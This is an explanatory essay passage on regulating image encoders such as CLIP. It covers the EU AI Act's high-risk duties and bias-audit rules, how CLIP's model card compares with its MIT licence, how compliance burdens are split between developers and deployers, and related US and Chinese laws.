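Builders of high-risk systems will have to use training and test data that meet quality criteria, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system and complete a conformity assessment. They have little official guidance so far. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, and the missing standards were one reason for the postponement. A system already in use when the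 duties begin is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, but public authorities' high-risk systems must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

A classifier that sorts street photographs by vehicle to help a city plan parking fits none of the categories in the table. It could become high-risk if it were used as a safety component of critical infrastructure, for example to decide when to stop traffic for an ambulance. Under the 2026 amendments, systems that serve only efficiency or convenience are not safety components unless their failure would endanger people.

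The city also needs to check the classes "child" and "wheelchair user" from its bias audit. Age and disability are protected characteristics, so sorting people by them could come close to biometric categorisation. The city can lower that risk by discarding those labels immediately and keeping only the vehicle counts. EU data protection law applies to the photographs regardless, because people in them may be identifiable.

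An amendment, Article 4a, makes bias audits easier by letting providers and deployers of any AI system process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias. For systems that are not high-risk, the article allows these checks but does not require them.

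### CLIP's model card and licence

A model card is a document in which developers describe a model's intended uses and limits. CLIP's model card, on Hugging Face's *clip vit large patch14* page, lists every deployed use as out of scope, whether commercial or not. It advises against even image search in a constrained setting unless the model has been thoroughly tested on a fixed set of classes. Surveillance and face recognition are out of scope regardless of how well the model performs.

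CLIP's licence is far more permissive. Roboflow's *OpenAI CLIP* page lists it as the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model commercially if they keep the copyright notice. A company that sells a product built on CLIP can therefore ignore the model card and still comply with the licence.

| Source of the limit | Main limit | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP's model card | No deployment, surveillance or face recognition | Probably nobody directly |
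| MIT licence | Keep the copyright notice | The copyright holder |
| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Documentation, copyright policy, data summary | The Commission, through its AI Office |
| AI Act, bans and high-risk duties | Depends on the use | Mostly national authorities |

The first row is an inference from the licence, which does not make following the model card's advice a condition of use. A buyer can still make the card's limits enforceable by writing them into a contract with a supplier. A deployer who ignored a clear published warning would also find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

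OpenAI could have put the limits into the licence. But if the licence had banned all deployment, CLIP would have lost its open-source status under the Commission's interpretation, which excludes licences that restrict use to research or non-commercial purposes. A ban on surveillance alone might have been allowed, because the Commission accepts safety terms that are proportionate, objective and aimed at uses with a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights.

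The Act gives a supplier's statements legal weight in some situations. If a customer turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to hand over documentation, disclose known failures and give technical access for testing. The provider is exempt if it clearly specified that its system should not be made high-risk. This rule covers systems, not models on their own, so CLIP's model card would not trigger it, but a company selling an image-search product could protect itself with similar wording.

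### Who should carry the duties

The Future of Life Institute wanted the original developers to bear most of the compliance burden. One flaw in a widely used model can spread to many products, and small European companies that build on the model cannot inspect how an American or Chinese company trained it. The institute argued that having one developer assess a model is cheaper than having hundreds of customers repeat the work. It proposed that developers assess foreseeable misuse, register their systems and pass an independent conformity assessment before release. It also cited a warning from the Dutch organisation ALLAI that leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act would put the whole compliance burden on their users.

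Evidence on CLIP supports part of this case. Only the developer knows what was in the training data, and errors do carry over from an encoder to the systems built on it. But a developer's assessment cannot be enough, because the deployer chooses the classes, the threshold and the cameras. Anyone carrying out a conformity assessment of CLIP in 2021 would have had to guess all of these choices, and OpenAI's test with the class "child" showed that just one can make a large difference.

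It is sensible to divide duties according to what each party knows. Developers should disclose the training data, the known failures and the effects of filtering, while deployers should test the model on their own classes and images and take responsibility for the results. The European Union's AI Act roughly follows this division for general-purpose models in high-risk systems, but it leaves a gap for encoders. Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with its builder on the information, technical access and help the builder needs, but the Act exempts components that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence, unless they are general-purpose AI models.

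If a free dual encoder is not a general-purpose model, its developer owes the builder of a high-risk system nothing under this rule. A hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic product on such an encoder could not demand information about the encoder's training data and would have to find its limits by testing alone. This gap is a better reason to treat large encoders as general-purpose models than their parameter count is. Lawmakers could also close the gap more narrowly by requiring a basic data summary for any widely used component.

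### The United States and China

The United States has no federal counterpart to the AI Act, and its state laws apply mainly to how encoders are used. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 700 times what Florence's training would have used with its hardware running at full speed. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 is more relevant to image search. It requires private companies to get consent before collecting scans of face geometry, and it lets individuals sue. Whether an embedding of a whole photograph counts as such a scan is debatable, but a company that uses embeddings to find one person's face repeatedly has a much weaker defence than one that uses them to sort pictures of scooters.

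China's 2023 interim measures on generative AI cover services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public. They apply to a public chatbot that contains an image encoder, but not to an encoder that only classifies pictures. China's rules on face recognition, in force since June 2025, require a specific purpose and sufficient necessity for its use. A developer who sells the same image-search product in all three places therefore has to check, above all, whether customers can use it to identify people.
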